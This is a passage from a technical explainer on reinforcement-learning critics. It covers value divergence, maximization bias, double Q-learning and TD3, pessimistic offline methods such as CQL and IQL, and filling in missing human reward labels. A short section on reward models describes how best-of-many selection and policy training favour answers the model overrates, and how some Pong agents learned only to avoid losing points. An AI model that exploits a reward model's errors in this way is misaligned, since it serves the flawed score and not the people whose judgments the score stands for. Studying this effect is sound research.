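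A programmer can also prevent divergence by making the policy imitate the data, but this limits the policy if the data are poor. Yue and colleagues varied the strength of this constraint in an offline method called Diffusion-QL on a maze task. With a weak constraint, the robot did fairly well at first, but then its values diverged and its score fell to zero. A strong constraint kept the values stable, but the robot copied the recorded behavior too closely and never got out of the maze. Adding layer normalization to the weakly constrained version gave stable values and good scores. Across six maze tasks, their method averaged 80.8 points, far above Diffusion-QL's 29.6 but only slightly above the 77.2 of the best earlier method in their comparison.

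The clearest benefit came when data were scarce. Yue and colleagues kept a random 10% or 1% of the individual steps from the datasets for nine simulated walking and running tasks, which broke the recordings into pieces. In a complete recording, the state used to compute one step's target is also the start of the next step, so training corrects its value directly, but in a 1% sample that next step is usually missing.

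With 1% of the data, all the standard methods diverged, including those designed to keep values low or stay close to recorded actions. They scored between about 50 and 150 in total over the nine tasks. Layer normalization raised the total from 50 to 300 for conservative Q-learning, and from 70 to 228 for TD3+BC, which adds imitation to the TD3 algorithm. A total of 300 is only about 33 points per task, compared with more than 90 for the best methods on the full datasets. Layer normalization changed little on the full datasets.

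The test with 1% of the data removed whole steps but kept the simulator's own reward on every remaining step, so it did not test sparse human labels. A robot with thousands of hours of recordings and only a few labels has the opposite problem. It has plenty of connected steps to constrain its values, but few rewards to determine what those values should be. Layer normalization helps constrain the values but does not make up for the missing rewards.

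### Target networks and bounded outputs

PVP computes its targets with a slowly changing copy of the critic, called a *target network*. Some programs refresh the copy at intervals, and others move it a little towards the critic at each step. Either way, an update to the critic no longer immediately moves the target it is being trained towards.

This slows the growth in the two-state example but doesn't stop it. If the copy has a weight of w̄, both targets stay at 2γw̄ until the next refresh. Training then moves w towards the value that best fits those targets:

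w = 1.2γw̄

At γ = 0.99, this is 1.188w̄, so each refresh raises the weight by almost 19%. With a refresh every 100 updates, the weight reaches only 1.19 after the first 100 updates, compared with 99 without the copy, but it still passes 99 after about 2,700 updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that target networks only delayed divergence in this example, but the networks helped a good deal in Atari games. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) also explains why target networks don't resolve the problem for linear TD learning.

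Layer normalization may sometimes replace the slow copy, called the target network. Yue and colleagues removed the target network from SAC, a widely used actor-critic method, in two online robot simulations. SAC's scores then stayed close to zero unless the researchers added layer normalization, which brought the scores up to those of the standard version.

Another remedy is to train the critic with a *classification loss*. The programmer divides the possible range of values into bins, and the critic predicts a probability for each bin. The value estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by those probabilities, so it can't grow beyond the range of the bins. This suits human success marks, where a value between 0 and 1 can represent the chance of success.

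Limiting the range doesn't make the values right, however. Suppose the programmer caps every target at 1 and leaves the rest of the two-state critic unchanged. If w starts slightly above 0, it grows as before until the targets hit the limit, then settles at 0.6. This gives the doorway a value of 0.6 and the parking spot a value of 1.2, which the program would display as 1. The critic now estimates a 60% chance of success at the doorway and certain success at the parking spot, in a task where nobody has ever recorded a success.

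Researchers still treat divergence as a problem. Lim and Lee's proof covers only linear approximators, and Kang lists the deadly triad among the limits of methods that infer rewards from recorded decisions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning has no general guarantee of convergence when values aren't stored in a table, and that small implementation choices can determine whether an algorithm converges or diverges. These papers are evidence that programmers still have to guard against divergence, but they don't show how often current critics diverge, and the 2018 percentages are a poor guide to the current rate.

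### Finite and wrong

Unbounded growth is easy to notice because the program crashes or the estimates exceed the limit of 1/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. If a critic's values are wrong but stay within that limit, neither of these signs appears.

Some algorithms can't diverge but may still never settle on an answer. Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights of two popular methods stay within a bounded region, although they may oscillate forever. One of these methods was used to train TD-Gammon, a well-known backgammon program. The proof rules out infinite values, but the values may still depend on when training stops.

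The temporary inflation in the Atari runs is another case. For part of the training, the agent used value estimates in the millions to choose its actions, and therefore its new data. Checking only the final values would not have revealed this. If a robot's critic went through a similar phase, the robot could spend hours collecting experience in places that no one had labeled as good.

High values don't always lead to bad decisions, either. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that runs with unrealistic values generally scored worse, but some plain Q-learning runs had values of around 1,000 and still scored well, probably because the values kept the actions in roughly the right order. A limit on the size of the values would flag these runs but miss a critic that gave the better of two actions 0.4 and the worse one 0.6.

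Even the TD error can be zero when the values are wrong. Suppose every reward is 0 and the true values of the doorway and the parking spot are both 0. The only recording shows the robot driving from the doorway to the parking spot, and it stops without marking the end of the episode. Each state has its own table entry, and the parking spot's value happens to start at 5. TD learning moves the doorway's value to 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 and leaves it there. No recorded step starts at the parking spot, so nothing corrects the 5, and the TD error on the whole dataset is 0. Rawat includes a similar simulated problem, about when to replace an engine, in which the Bellman error is zero but the error in the values is large.

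## Why taking the maximum favors actions nobody judged

In the last example, a parking spot kept a wrong value of 5 because no recorded step started there. That value could just as easily have been too low. But Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate among the next actions, so it tends to include estimates that are too high and leave out those that are too low.

### The largest of ten errors

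Suppose a robot can take ten actions, each with a true value of 0. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54.

If every action leads back to a similar state, the bias b in the target enters the next target too, along with a new selection among errors:

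b ← γ(b + 1.54)

The bias stops growing at 1.54γ/(1 − γ), which is about 152 at γ = 0.99. If labels lie between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 100. Half of the bias builds up in the first 69 updates. Errors a hundredth as large still produce a bias of 1.5, which is more than the value of one approval.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect and derived the recursion. They assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, for which the largest of n errors averages

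c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is the worst case, in which all n actions are equally good. If one action is clearly best, errors rarely change which estimate is highest, and the bias is close to 0.

They also calculated when the bias would ruin a task like the corridor, where the only reward is a 1 at the goal. Values should fall with distance from the goal. With a bias of c at every step, they rise with distance if

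γ > 1/(1 + c)

At γ = 0.99, a c just over 0.01 would be enough to make the estimates favor staying away from the dock, even though the person correctly approved of docking and the critic learned that approval.

Thrun and Schwartz tested this on a simulated robot that had five actions and had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Their best function approximator failed completely at γ = 0.98. A less successful one often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1. The divergence described in the previous section could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of taking the maximum.

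A later experiment, in van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning*, stored the values in a table, which ruled out function approximation as a source of error. It applied Q-learning to roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option to stop playing for a payoff of $0. A one-dollar bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 updates of every action at γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The errors came from the randomness of the spins. A different step-size schedule reduced the values to about $9.60, still far above the $0 for leaving.

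### Correlated errors

The figure of 152 assumes that the ten errors are independent. If all ten estimates are too high or too low by the same amount, the maximum is off by that amount too, and its error averages to zero. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected maximum error is 1.54√(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, this is half the value for independent errors, and the bias in the loop settles near 76.

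A neural network's errors for similar actions are usually correlated, because it uses the same weights to estimate their values. Thrun and Schwartz noted that such dependencies probably change the size of the bias but are hard to quantify. The figure of 152 therefore illustrates the bias but does not predict its size in any particular critic.

Correlation over time doesn't reduce the bias in the same way. If the network adds the same error to an action's target at every update, the maximum keeps selecting the same overrated action, and the average bias is still 152.

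### One approved grip and nine others

Sparse labels make the selection worse because they leave the value estimates for some actions with much larger errors than others. Suppose a robot can grip a cup in ten ways. A person has approved one grip many times, and the critic correctly values it at 0.8. The other nine are each worth 0.5, but nobody has tried or judged them, so the critic's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.3.

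The highest of the nine estimates averages 0.95. There is a 79% chance that at least one exceeds 0.8, in which case the robot chooses a grip nobody judged over the one the person approved. If five of the nine are judged accurately, the chance is still 50%, because any of the other four estimates could exceed 0.8.

More approvals of the good grip don't change these odds, because its value is already right. Labels, including disapprovals, on the other grips do change them. A dataset that contains only successes determines the values of good actions, but the estimates for bad actions can still be higher.

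An overrated unvisited action also raises the values of recorded actions that lead to its state, because their targets include the highest action value at the next state.

### Why practice can correct the error

A robot that is still practicing will try the overrated grip. If it drops the cup and receives a 0, its estimate for that grip falls. It may then try the next overrated grip, but after at most nine such failures it returns to the approved one. Overestimation can be useful during practice because it leads the robot to try actions it knows little about.

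The correction depends on a person or an automatic detector judging the new attempt. If the program records 0 whenever nobody is watching, it removes the overestimate, but it also lowers the value of a new grip that worked and erases the evidence that the robot had found another good grip.

An offline learner never tries the grip. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting problem *extrapolation error*, meaning unrealistic values for combinations of state and action that the data don't cover. They proved that, with a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset solves a slightly different task, in which an unvisited action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its starting value. A starting value of 1.54 in a table can therefore mislead the policy but can't grow, whereas a network's estimate can grow through the self-excitation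 described earlier.

Extrapolation can ruin a policy even when every recorded value is right. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, which we can picture as a workbench and a hallway. Pressing a button at the workbench earns 1 and moves the robot to the hallway. Walking back from the hallway earns 0. The data contain one example of each action. At γ = 0.9, the correct values are 5.26 for pressing at the workbench and 4.74 for walking back from the hallway.

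The learner in this example estimates an action's value in a new state from recorded examples of the same action. It therefore assigns pressing a value of 5.26 in the hallway too, where pressing earns nothing. The robot stays there and keeps pressing, even though the TD error on both recorded steps is 0.

### How researchers found the cause offline

Before these experiments, it was natural to expect an off-policy algorithm to learn from any sufficiently large dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this with DDPG, an actor-critic method, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each of three experiments, one agent controlled the robot and a second learned only from the recordings:

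- **Final buffer:** the first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the second then learned from all the recorded steps.
- **Concurrent:** both agents trained together for a million steps on the same growing dataset, but only the first chose the robot's actions.
- **Imitation:** the first agent was already trained, and the second learned from a million steps of its expert behavior.

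The second agent did much worse than the first in all three, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, and the second still did worse in every trial. The agents started from different random weights, and only the first had its preferred actions tested on the robot.

In the imitation experiment, the second agent soon chose actions that the expert never took, its values diverged, and it failed to learn. Copying the expert worked well on the same recordings, so they contained enough information to act well, but taking the maximum led the agent to choose actions missing from them. Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, BCQ, chooses only among actions similar to the recorded ones.

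In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) tested whether more data would solve the problem. They trained SAC on expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy's actual returns were negative, while the critic's value estimates were large and positive. If the cause were ordinary overfitting, larger datasets would be expected to close the gap, but they didn't.

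They explained the failure by following the error from one round of Q-learning to the next. If ζₖ is the total error after round k and δₖ is the new error made in that round, then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next actions. Training reduces δ only for recorded actions, but the maximum covers the others too. More recordings of the same expert behavior reduce errors that were already small.

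This explanation predicts that random data can be safer than expert data, because random behavior covers more actions. Kumar and colleagues compared datasets of a million steps each from random, partly trained and near-optimal policies. A standard method, TD3, often did well on the random data but failed on the near-optimal data. Their own method, BEAR, limits the policy to actions that the data support but lets it choose them more or less often than they appear in the data. It learned from all three kinds of data.

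Later in 2019, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found that when a single policy had produced all the data, even existing methods designed for fixed datasets failed to outperform that policy.

In the BCQ and BEAR experiments, the simulator supplied a reward for every recorded step, so the results show that actions missing from the data are enough to cause the failure. With sparse human labels, many recorded steps also lack a reliable reward.

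### Letting a second critic check the choice

Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to value it, so the error that wins the choice also enters the target. Double Q-learning separates the two jobs. It keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and picks one at random to update after each step. To update Q_A:

1. Find the action a* with the highest value in the next state according to Q_A.
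2. Look up the value of a* in Q_B.
3. Move Q_A(s, a) towards r + γQ_B(s′, a*).

An update to Q_B swaps the roles. Each recorded step updates only one table, so the tables' errors are largely independent. Q_B is then no more likely to overrate an action that Q_A overrates by luck than any other action. In the example with ten equal actions, the bias falls from 1.54 to 0. In the roulette experiment, the values approached the correct ones much faster than with ordinary Q-learning.

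van Hasselt proved that the method can err in the other direction when the actions aren't equally good. If both critics know that the approved grip is worth 0.8 but have independent errors for the other nine, the choosing critic picks one of the nine 79% of the time. The other critic values that pick at 0.5 on average. The expected target, before discounting, is therefore 0.56 when the best grip is worth 0.8. With a single critic, it would be 0.96.

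This idea needed changes for actor-critic methods. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) first tried using the target network as the second critic, as deep Q-networks often do. The actor changed so slowly that the critic and its older copy stayed too similar, and the overestimation was about as bad as before. Two separately trained critics did better but still overestimated, because they learned from the same recordings and from each other's targets.

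Their method, TD3, therefore uses the lower of the two estimates:

target = r + γ min[ Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′) ]

Here a′ is the action chosen by a slowly changing copy of the actor, plus a little random noise. The noise gives similar actions similar values, so the actor can't exploit a narrow peak in one critic. Both critics train towards this target, but the actor learns only from the first critic, and less often than the critics do.

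Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates has a drawback. The table repeats the earlier calculation for two critics with independent errors of standard deviation 1. The first critic chooses the action, and the loop has γ = 0.99.

| Target uses | Ten equal actions: bias per step | In the loop | Only one action: bias per step | In the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first critic | +1.54 | +152 | 0 | 0 |
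| The second critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The lower of the two | −0.05 | −5 | −0.56 | −56 |

With ten actions, the first critic's estimate for its highest-valued action is usually too high, so the minimum of the two estimates is usually the second critic's, which is unbiased. If there is only one action, no selection takes place and there is no overestimate to correct, so the minimum tends to be too low. An actor that changes slowly falls between these cases.

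Fujimoto and colleagues accepted this risk because the actor avoids underrated actions, so errors in those actions' values spread less. That argument is weaker when every available action is underrated, because a low value then passes back to earlier states whichever action the actor picks. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) builds on TD3 to reduce its underestimation.

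The minimum of two critics' estimates is also too high when both overrate the same unvisited grip. In the BCQ study, Fujimoto and colleagues trained groups of four and ten critics on expert recordings and had the actor choose actions on which the critics' estimates agreed. The values became stable, but the actor still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ.

### Recent tests

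TD3's minimum is still in use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis about agents that must handle new tasks without further training, builds partly on TD3 and its two critics.

Double DQN, the usual deep version of double Q-learning, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it as the second. In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) returned to the original method and trained two value functions, each using the other in its targets. They tested a version with two separate networks and a version with one network that had two outputs on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game.

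Both versions scored better overall than Double DQN and overestimated less. The separate networks mostly underestimated, while the shared network's overestimation was closer to Double DQN's. But the separate networks didn't clearly play better than the shared network. Their mean score was higher, though a few games can dominate a mean, and their median score was slightly lower.

Language models make it harder to get two critics that differ, because both usually start from the same pretrained network. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that two such critics gave nearly identical values and adding the second helped little. Training them on different answers to the same questions made their values differ and improved the results. This shows that a second critic adds little if its errors match the first one's, but it doesn't test taking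 the minimum of their values, because the method averages the critics and trains them on observed returns.

### The same selection in a reward model

A learned reward model has a similar weakness. If a program generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it selects for the model's errors as well as for quality.

Suppose the answers' true quality is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model scores nearly all of them correctly. One answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the model misses. The model gives it a 5, while a person would give it −2. The average scores of the winning answer are:

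| Answers compared | Reward model's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

A moderate search improves the answers, but a longer one mostly finds answers that the reward model overrates. Training a policy on the model's scores can have the same effect. When Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons only at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. New comparisons correct a reward model much as new attempts correct a critic, because both cover the behavior that the selection has favored.

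The reward model's errors don't grow through bootstrapping. It trains on people's judgments, not on its own estimates, so the flawed answer's score stays at 5 however many answers the program compares. A critic's error, by contrast, can enter its next target and grow from 1.54 to 152. A critic trained on a reward model's scores can have both problems, and two critics trained on the same reward model share its mistakes.

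The two errors also require different checks. Comparing a critic's estimates with the returns that follow can reveal the critic's overestimation, but not the reward model's. To detect the reward model's overestimation, a person has to judge some of the actions the policy now prefers.

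## What pessimism and missing labels do to the human signal

An offline learner can't test an overrated action, so designers make it *pessimistic*, meaning it avoids actions the data don't cover or gives them lower values. The usual methods base this caution on how often the robot did something in the recordings, not on what people thought of it.

Suppose a robot uses only two grips to pick up a cup in the recordings, a firm one in 80% of them and a gentle one in the other 20%. Human labels give the firm grip a value of 0.5 and the gentle grip a value of 0.8.

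### Keeping the policy near the data

One family of methods keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior. The simplest, TD3+BC, comes from Fujimoto and Gu's *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which changes only the actor's update in TD3. The actor learns to maximize

c·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the actor's action, a is the recorded action and c is the weight of the critic's value. As *SelfBC* (2024) explains, the critic trains exactly as in TD3. Its values change only because the next action in each target now comes from a more cautious actor.

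The squared penalty depends entirely on which actions the data contains. Human labels can move the actor only through the slope of Q, and the best action lies c/2 times that slope away from the average recorded action. The data may not contain that average action. If the firm grip uses 8 newtons and the gentle one 2, the penalty pulls the actor towards the average of 6.8 newtons, which nobody recorded.

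### Lowering values where the data are thin

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) changes the critic instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues designed it in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) to produce estimates that lie below the true values. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), which uses CQL to train teams of agents, writes the loss as the ordinary TD loss plus

α ( E[Q(s, a) for a drawn from μ] − E[Q(s, a) for recorded a] )

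α is the strength of the penalty, and μ is a rule for drawing actions, for example uniformly from all possible ones. The first term lowers the values of the drawn actions, and the second raises the values of recorded ones.

In a table, with half the squared TD error as the TD loss, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α [ μ(a | s) / p(a | s) − 1 ]

where p(a | s) is the share of recorded steps from s that use action a. If μ draws the two grips equally often and α = 0.2, the firm grip rises from 0.5 to 0.575 and the gentle one falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The robot now prefers the grip that people rated lower, because it appears more often in the data. Recording more cups in the same proportions leaves this shift unchanged. For a grip missing from the data, p is 0, so no TD error counters the penalty and the value keeps falling for as long as training lasts.

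The pessimistic adjustment also affects the values of earlier states. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes conservative values as ordinary values for a modified reward. Bootstrapping passes that modification back just as it passes back a label.

CQL can be too pessimistic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces CQL's one-step targets with multi-step ones, which include more recorded rewards. This method consistently beat one-step methods on D4RL. It also brings the values closer to those of the recorded behavior, so the habits of whoever collected the data still influence them.

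### Using only recorded actions

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never uses the value of an unrecorded action in a target. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still teaches it. A separate network V learns to minimize

E[ |τ − 1{Q(s, a) < V(s)}| · (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ]

over recorded actions. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when V is above Q and 0 otherwise, so an estimate that is too low costs τ times the squared error, and one that is too high costs 1 − τ times. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. As Rawat explains, it approaches the value of the best recorded action as τ approaches 1. The critic then trains Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′). Finally, the actor copies the recorded actions, giving each a weight of exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), a formula that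 *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) also uses.

IQL doesn't directly lower any value, so the two grips keep their values of 0.5 and 0.8. But the value of the state depends on how often each grip occurs. At τ = 0.7, V(s) is 0.61. If 80% of the recordings had shown the gentle grip, V(s) would be 0.77 with the same human labels, and the values of earlier states would change too.

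### Zeros for missing labels

These methods need a reward for every recorded step, but people usually label only some steps. Yu and colleagues tested the simplest solution, giving every unlabeled step the lowest possible reward, normally 0. The programmer in the corridor example did the same with the first four steps.

They proved a lower limit on how well the resulting policy performs:

J(π) ≥ J(π_data) − reward bias − sampling error + improvement

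J is the true expected return, π is the learned policy, and π_data is the behavior in the labeled and unlabeled recordings combined. The three other terms are:

- **Reward bias:** the effect of the false zeros, equal to 1/(1 − γ) · Σ [d_data(s, a) − d_π(s, a)] · (1 − f(s, a)) · r(s, a). Here d is the share of time, discounted, that each policy spends on an action, f is the labeled share of its recordings, and r is its true reward.
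- **Sampling error:** the effect of having few recordings. It grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and with the distance between the two policies, and shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings.
- **Improvement:** a minimum for how much better the learned policy looks than the recorded behavior when the false zeros count as real rewards.

Adding unlabeled recordings reduces the sampling error but may increase the reward bias. Yu and colleagues argue that this trade-off is worthwhile in long tasks, because the bias grows linearly with the horizon 1/(1 − γ) while the sampling error grows quadratically. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the bias by 10 and the sampling error by 100. With enough unlabeled data, the sampling error also grows only linearly, but the full dataset must be larger than its labeled part by a factor of about the horizon squared, or 10,000 at γ = 0.99. In their tests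 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the ratio was about 100.

The two growth rates also describe upper bounds on the errors, not the errors themselves. More data can shrink the sampling error towards zero, but the bias remains if the share of labeled steps stays the same. The proof assumes that the data contain every action in every state, so it doesn't apply to actions missing from the data.

### Random gaps and uneven gaps

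Suppose a person labels a random 10% of all steps and the rest are given a reward of zero. On average, each action's reward becomes a tenth of its true reward, so every value also shrinks to a tenth and the ranking stays the same. In the bound, f is 0.1 everywhere, and the reward bias is negative whenever the learned policy is better than the recorded one. The false zeros therefore do no harm by themselves.

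Pessimism complicates this, because its strength doesn't shrink with the labels. The gap between the two grips falls from 0.3 to 0.03. CQL needed a strength above 0.16 to reverse their order, but now 0.016 is enough. With IQL at β = 3, the actor used to give each gentle grip about 2.5 times the weight of a firm one. Now it gives only 1.1 times the weight, which is close to plain imitation. TD3+BC avoids the problem by rescaling the critic's values. With CQL or IQL, a programmer would have to retune the pessimism when the share of labeled steps changes.

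Uneven labeling can reverse the ranking even without pessimism. Suppose a robot can take two routes. Route A has a true reward of 1, and people labeled 50% of its recordings. Route B is better, with a true reward of 2, but it runs through a part of the building where people rarely watch, so only 5% of its recordings have labels. With zeros for the rest, the average rewards are:

- Route A: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
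- Route B: 0.05 × 2 = 0.1

The robot chooses A, although every human label was correct. If half the recordings show each route, the recorded behavior earned 1.5 on average. Route A contributes −0.25 to the reward bias and route B contributes 0.95, for a total of 0.7. Under the filled-in rewards, always taking A earns 0.5 and the recorded behavior earns 0.3, so the apparent improvement is 0.2. Ignoring sampling error, the learned policy earns 1.5 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 1, which is less than the robot earned before training.

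More recordings with the same shares of labels would only make the learner more likely to pick the wrong route. Route B gets the higher average once people label more than 25% of its recordings. Dividing each route's average by its labeled share also restores the true rewards of 1 and 2, but the program must record which zeros are missing labels.

Shifting the lowest reward to 0 can cause trouble too. If a person gives −1 for every step until the robot docks, adding 1 to every label makes them all 0, and the rewards no longer favor docking.

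### Zeros against learned reward models

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of filling in missing rewards, both using CQL: assigning zero to every unlabeled step, or predicting the reward with a model trained on the labeled steps. The labels came from the simulator's reward, not from people, and each test had 10,000 labeled steps from an expert policy. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze.

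| Task and unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Zeros | Reward model | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random behavior | 77.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, medium behavior | 77.1 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 64.6 |
| AntMaze, medium maze | 17.2 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 0.7 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

Filling in missing rewards with zeros scored higher than using a reward model in all four tests. Yu and colleagues argue that a false zero can only make a step look worse than it is, while a reward model may overrate some steps, which the policy then learns to favor. The result also depends on the number of labels. When the second Hopper test used 20,000 labeled steps instead of 10,000, the reward model's score rose from 51.7 to 96.7 and the score with zeros rose to 99.2, which left the difference between the two methods within the range of error.

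A weighted version, which relies more on unlabeled steps with high conservative values, raised the score with zeros from 64.4 to 78.3 in that test and from 33.1 to 47.1 in the large maze.

Zeros also did better on average in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The four tasks were opening and closing a door and a drawer, and each borrowed unlabeled recordings from the other three. The success rate was 56.4% with zeros, 41.0% with a reward model and 33.4% with labeled data alone. Yu and colleagues point out that about 60% of the borrowed data succeeded at the new task, so most of the zeros were wrong.

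Results varied widely between the tasks in that average. The door and drawer start closed, so almost all the data borrowed for the two closing tasks counts as a success. For closing the door, 99.2% of the borrowed data succeeded, and the reward model reached 99.3% while labeling with zeros reached only 12.3%. In a multi-task version of AntMaze, less than 5% of the borrowed data succeeded, so nearly all the zeros were correct.

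Other results suggest that the recordings mattered more than the labels. Yu and colleagues filtered the borrowed Meta-World data so that 5%, 50% or 90% of it showed success. With its rewards set to zero, the success rates were 21.4%, 54.3% and 57.4%. The best result came from the 90% data, where the zeros were wrong most often. On Hopper, they started with 10,000 labeled steps of random behavior. Adding a million unlabeled expert steps raised the score from 9.6 to 95.9, even though every expert step was given a reward of 0. Adding random behavior to 10,000 labeled steps of medium quality lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9.

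A learned reward can also include some pessimism. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) extends a method by Hu and colleagues that fits a reward model, lowers its predictions where it is uncertain, and uses the result to label the unlabeled steps. The bound on the method's error has one term that shrinks with more labeled data and another that shrinks with more unlabeled data, and only the second grows quadratically with the horizon.

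Suppose the robot took each route 100 times, and the method subtracts k/√n from a route's reward, where n is the number of labels for that route. With k = 1, route A gets 0.86 and route B gets 1.55, which is the right order. With k = 4, they get 0.43 and 0.21, and the order reverses again. Unlike the bias from zeros, this penalty shrinks as people add labels, even if they keep labeling A more often than B.

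### Good behavior from wrong labels

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced all the rewards with wrong ones by setting them to 0, drawing them at random, or reversing their sign. They trained five offline algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. Two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. The others were CQL, IQL and the Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return. Including tuning and additional tests, they trained about 16,000 agents.

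The table shows some of the D4RL scores, on a scale where an expert gets about 100. Walker2d is a two-legged walker, and "mixed" data come from many different policies.

| Dataset (score of recorded behavior) | Algorithm | True rewards | True rewards, falls removed | All zero | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium (44.3) | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| | CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 89.0 |
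| Hopper, mixed (15.0) | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| | CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Walker2d, medium (62.0) | ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| | CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert (64.4) | ATAC | 91.5 | n/a | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| | CQL | 75.2 | n/a | 81.2 | 42.4 |

On the medium Hopper data, ATAC did better with all rewards set to zero than with the true rewards, and far better than the behavior it learned from. The robot in the data stayed up for an average of 457 steps, while ATAC's stayed up for almost the full 1,000. On data from a random policy, reversing the rewards raised ATAC's score from 5.6 to 30.5.

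Li and colleagues named the cause the *survival instinct*. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm has to do nearly as well as possible under any reward that agrees with the labels on recorded steps, including a reward that is very low everywhere else. In effect, it maximizes the labeled reward while staying within the recorded data.

Pessimism can rank behaviors without any labels. Suppose every recorded reward is 0 and a policy that leaves the data receives −1 at every step from then on. At γ = 0.99, a policy that leaves after 10 steps has a value of about −90, one that leaves after 50 steps about −61, and one that never leaves 0. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, so the only way to stay within the data is to keep hopping, which also earns a high true score.

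The guarantee requires enough pessimism, data that include the best policy's actions, and what Li and colleagues call *positive bias*, meaning that policies which stay within the data also do well by the true reward. Data from an optimal policy have this property, as do data in which better runs last longer. HalfCheetah's runs all have the same length, and ATAC did much worse with wrong rewards on HalfCheetah data from a mixture of medium and expert policies. The rewards also mattered more on the mixed Hopper data, because policies can stay within those data in many ways.

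The experiments used some information about the task besides the rewards. For each type of reward, Li and colleagues chose the algorithms' settings by measuring true performance, which a developer without true rewards couldn't do. For Hopper and Walker2d, before training on wrong rewards, they removed the steps in which the robot fell. Removing these steps sometimes affected the score more than changing the rewards did. On the medium Walker2d data, it lowered CQL's score from 81.4 to 2.1 even with the true rewards, so we can learn little about the effect of the labels from CQL's score of 2.0 with zero rewards. In Meta-World, they marked the end of an episode when the robot succeeded, which gives a pessimistic learner much the same information as a success label.

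### What good behavior says about the values

A robot's good performance is therefore weak evidence that its critic has learned what people judged to be good. If ATAC scores 94 on a dataset with all rewards set to zero, a score of 90 after training on human labels doesn't show that the labels had any effect. With reversed rewards, a critic can rate the worse of two recorded behaviors higher while the robot still scores above 90, because pessimism rules out most of the bad alternatives.

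The same doubt applies to tests of learning from human preferences. Li and colleagues note that Shin, Dragan and Brown, who study offline learning from preferences, also found that algorithms could do well on D4RL movement tasks with zero or random rewards. When a preference method succeeds on those datasets, the preferences may have contributed little.

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a comparison, and they measure a dataset's bias as

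best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score with wrong rewards)

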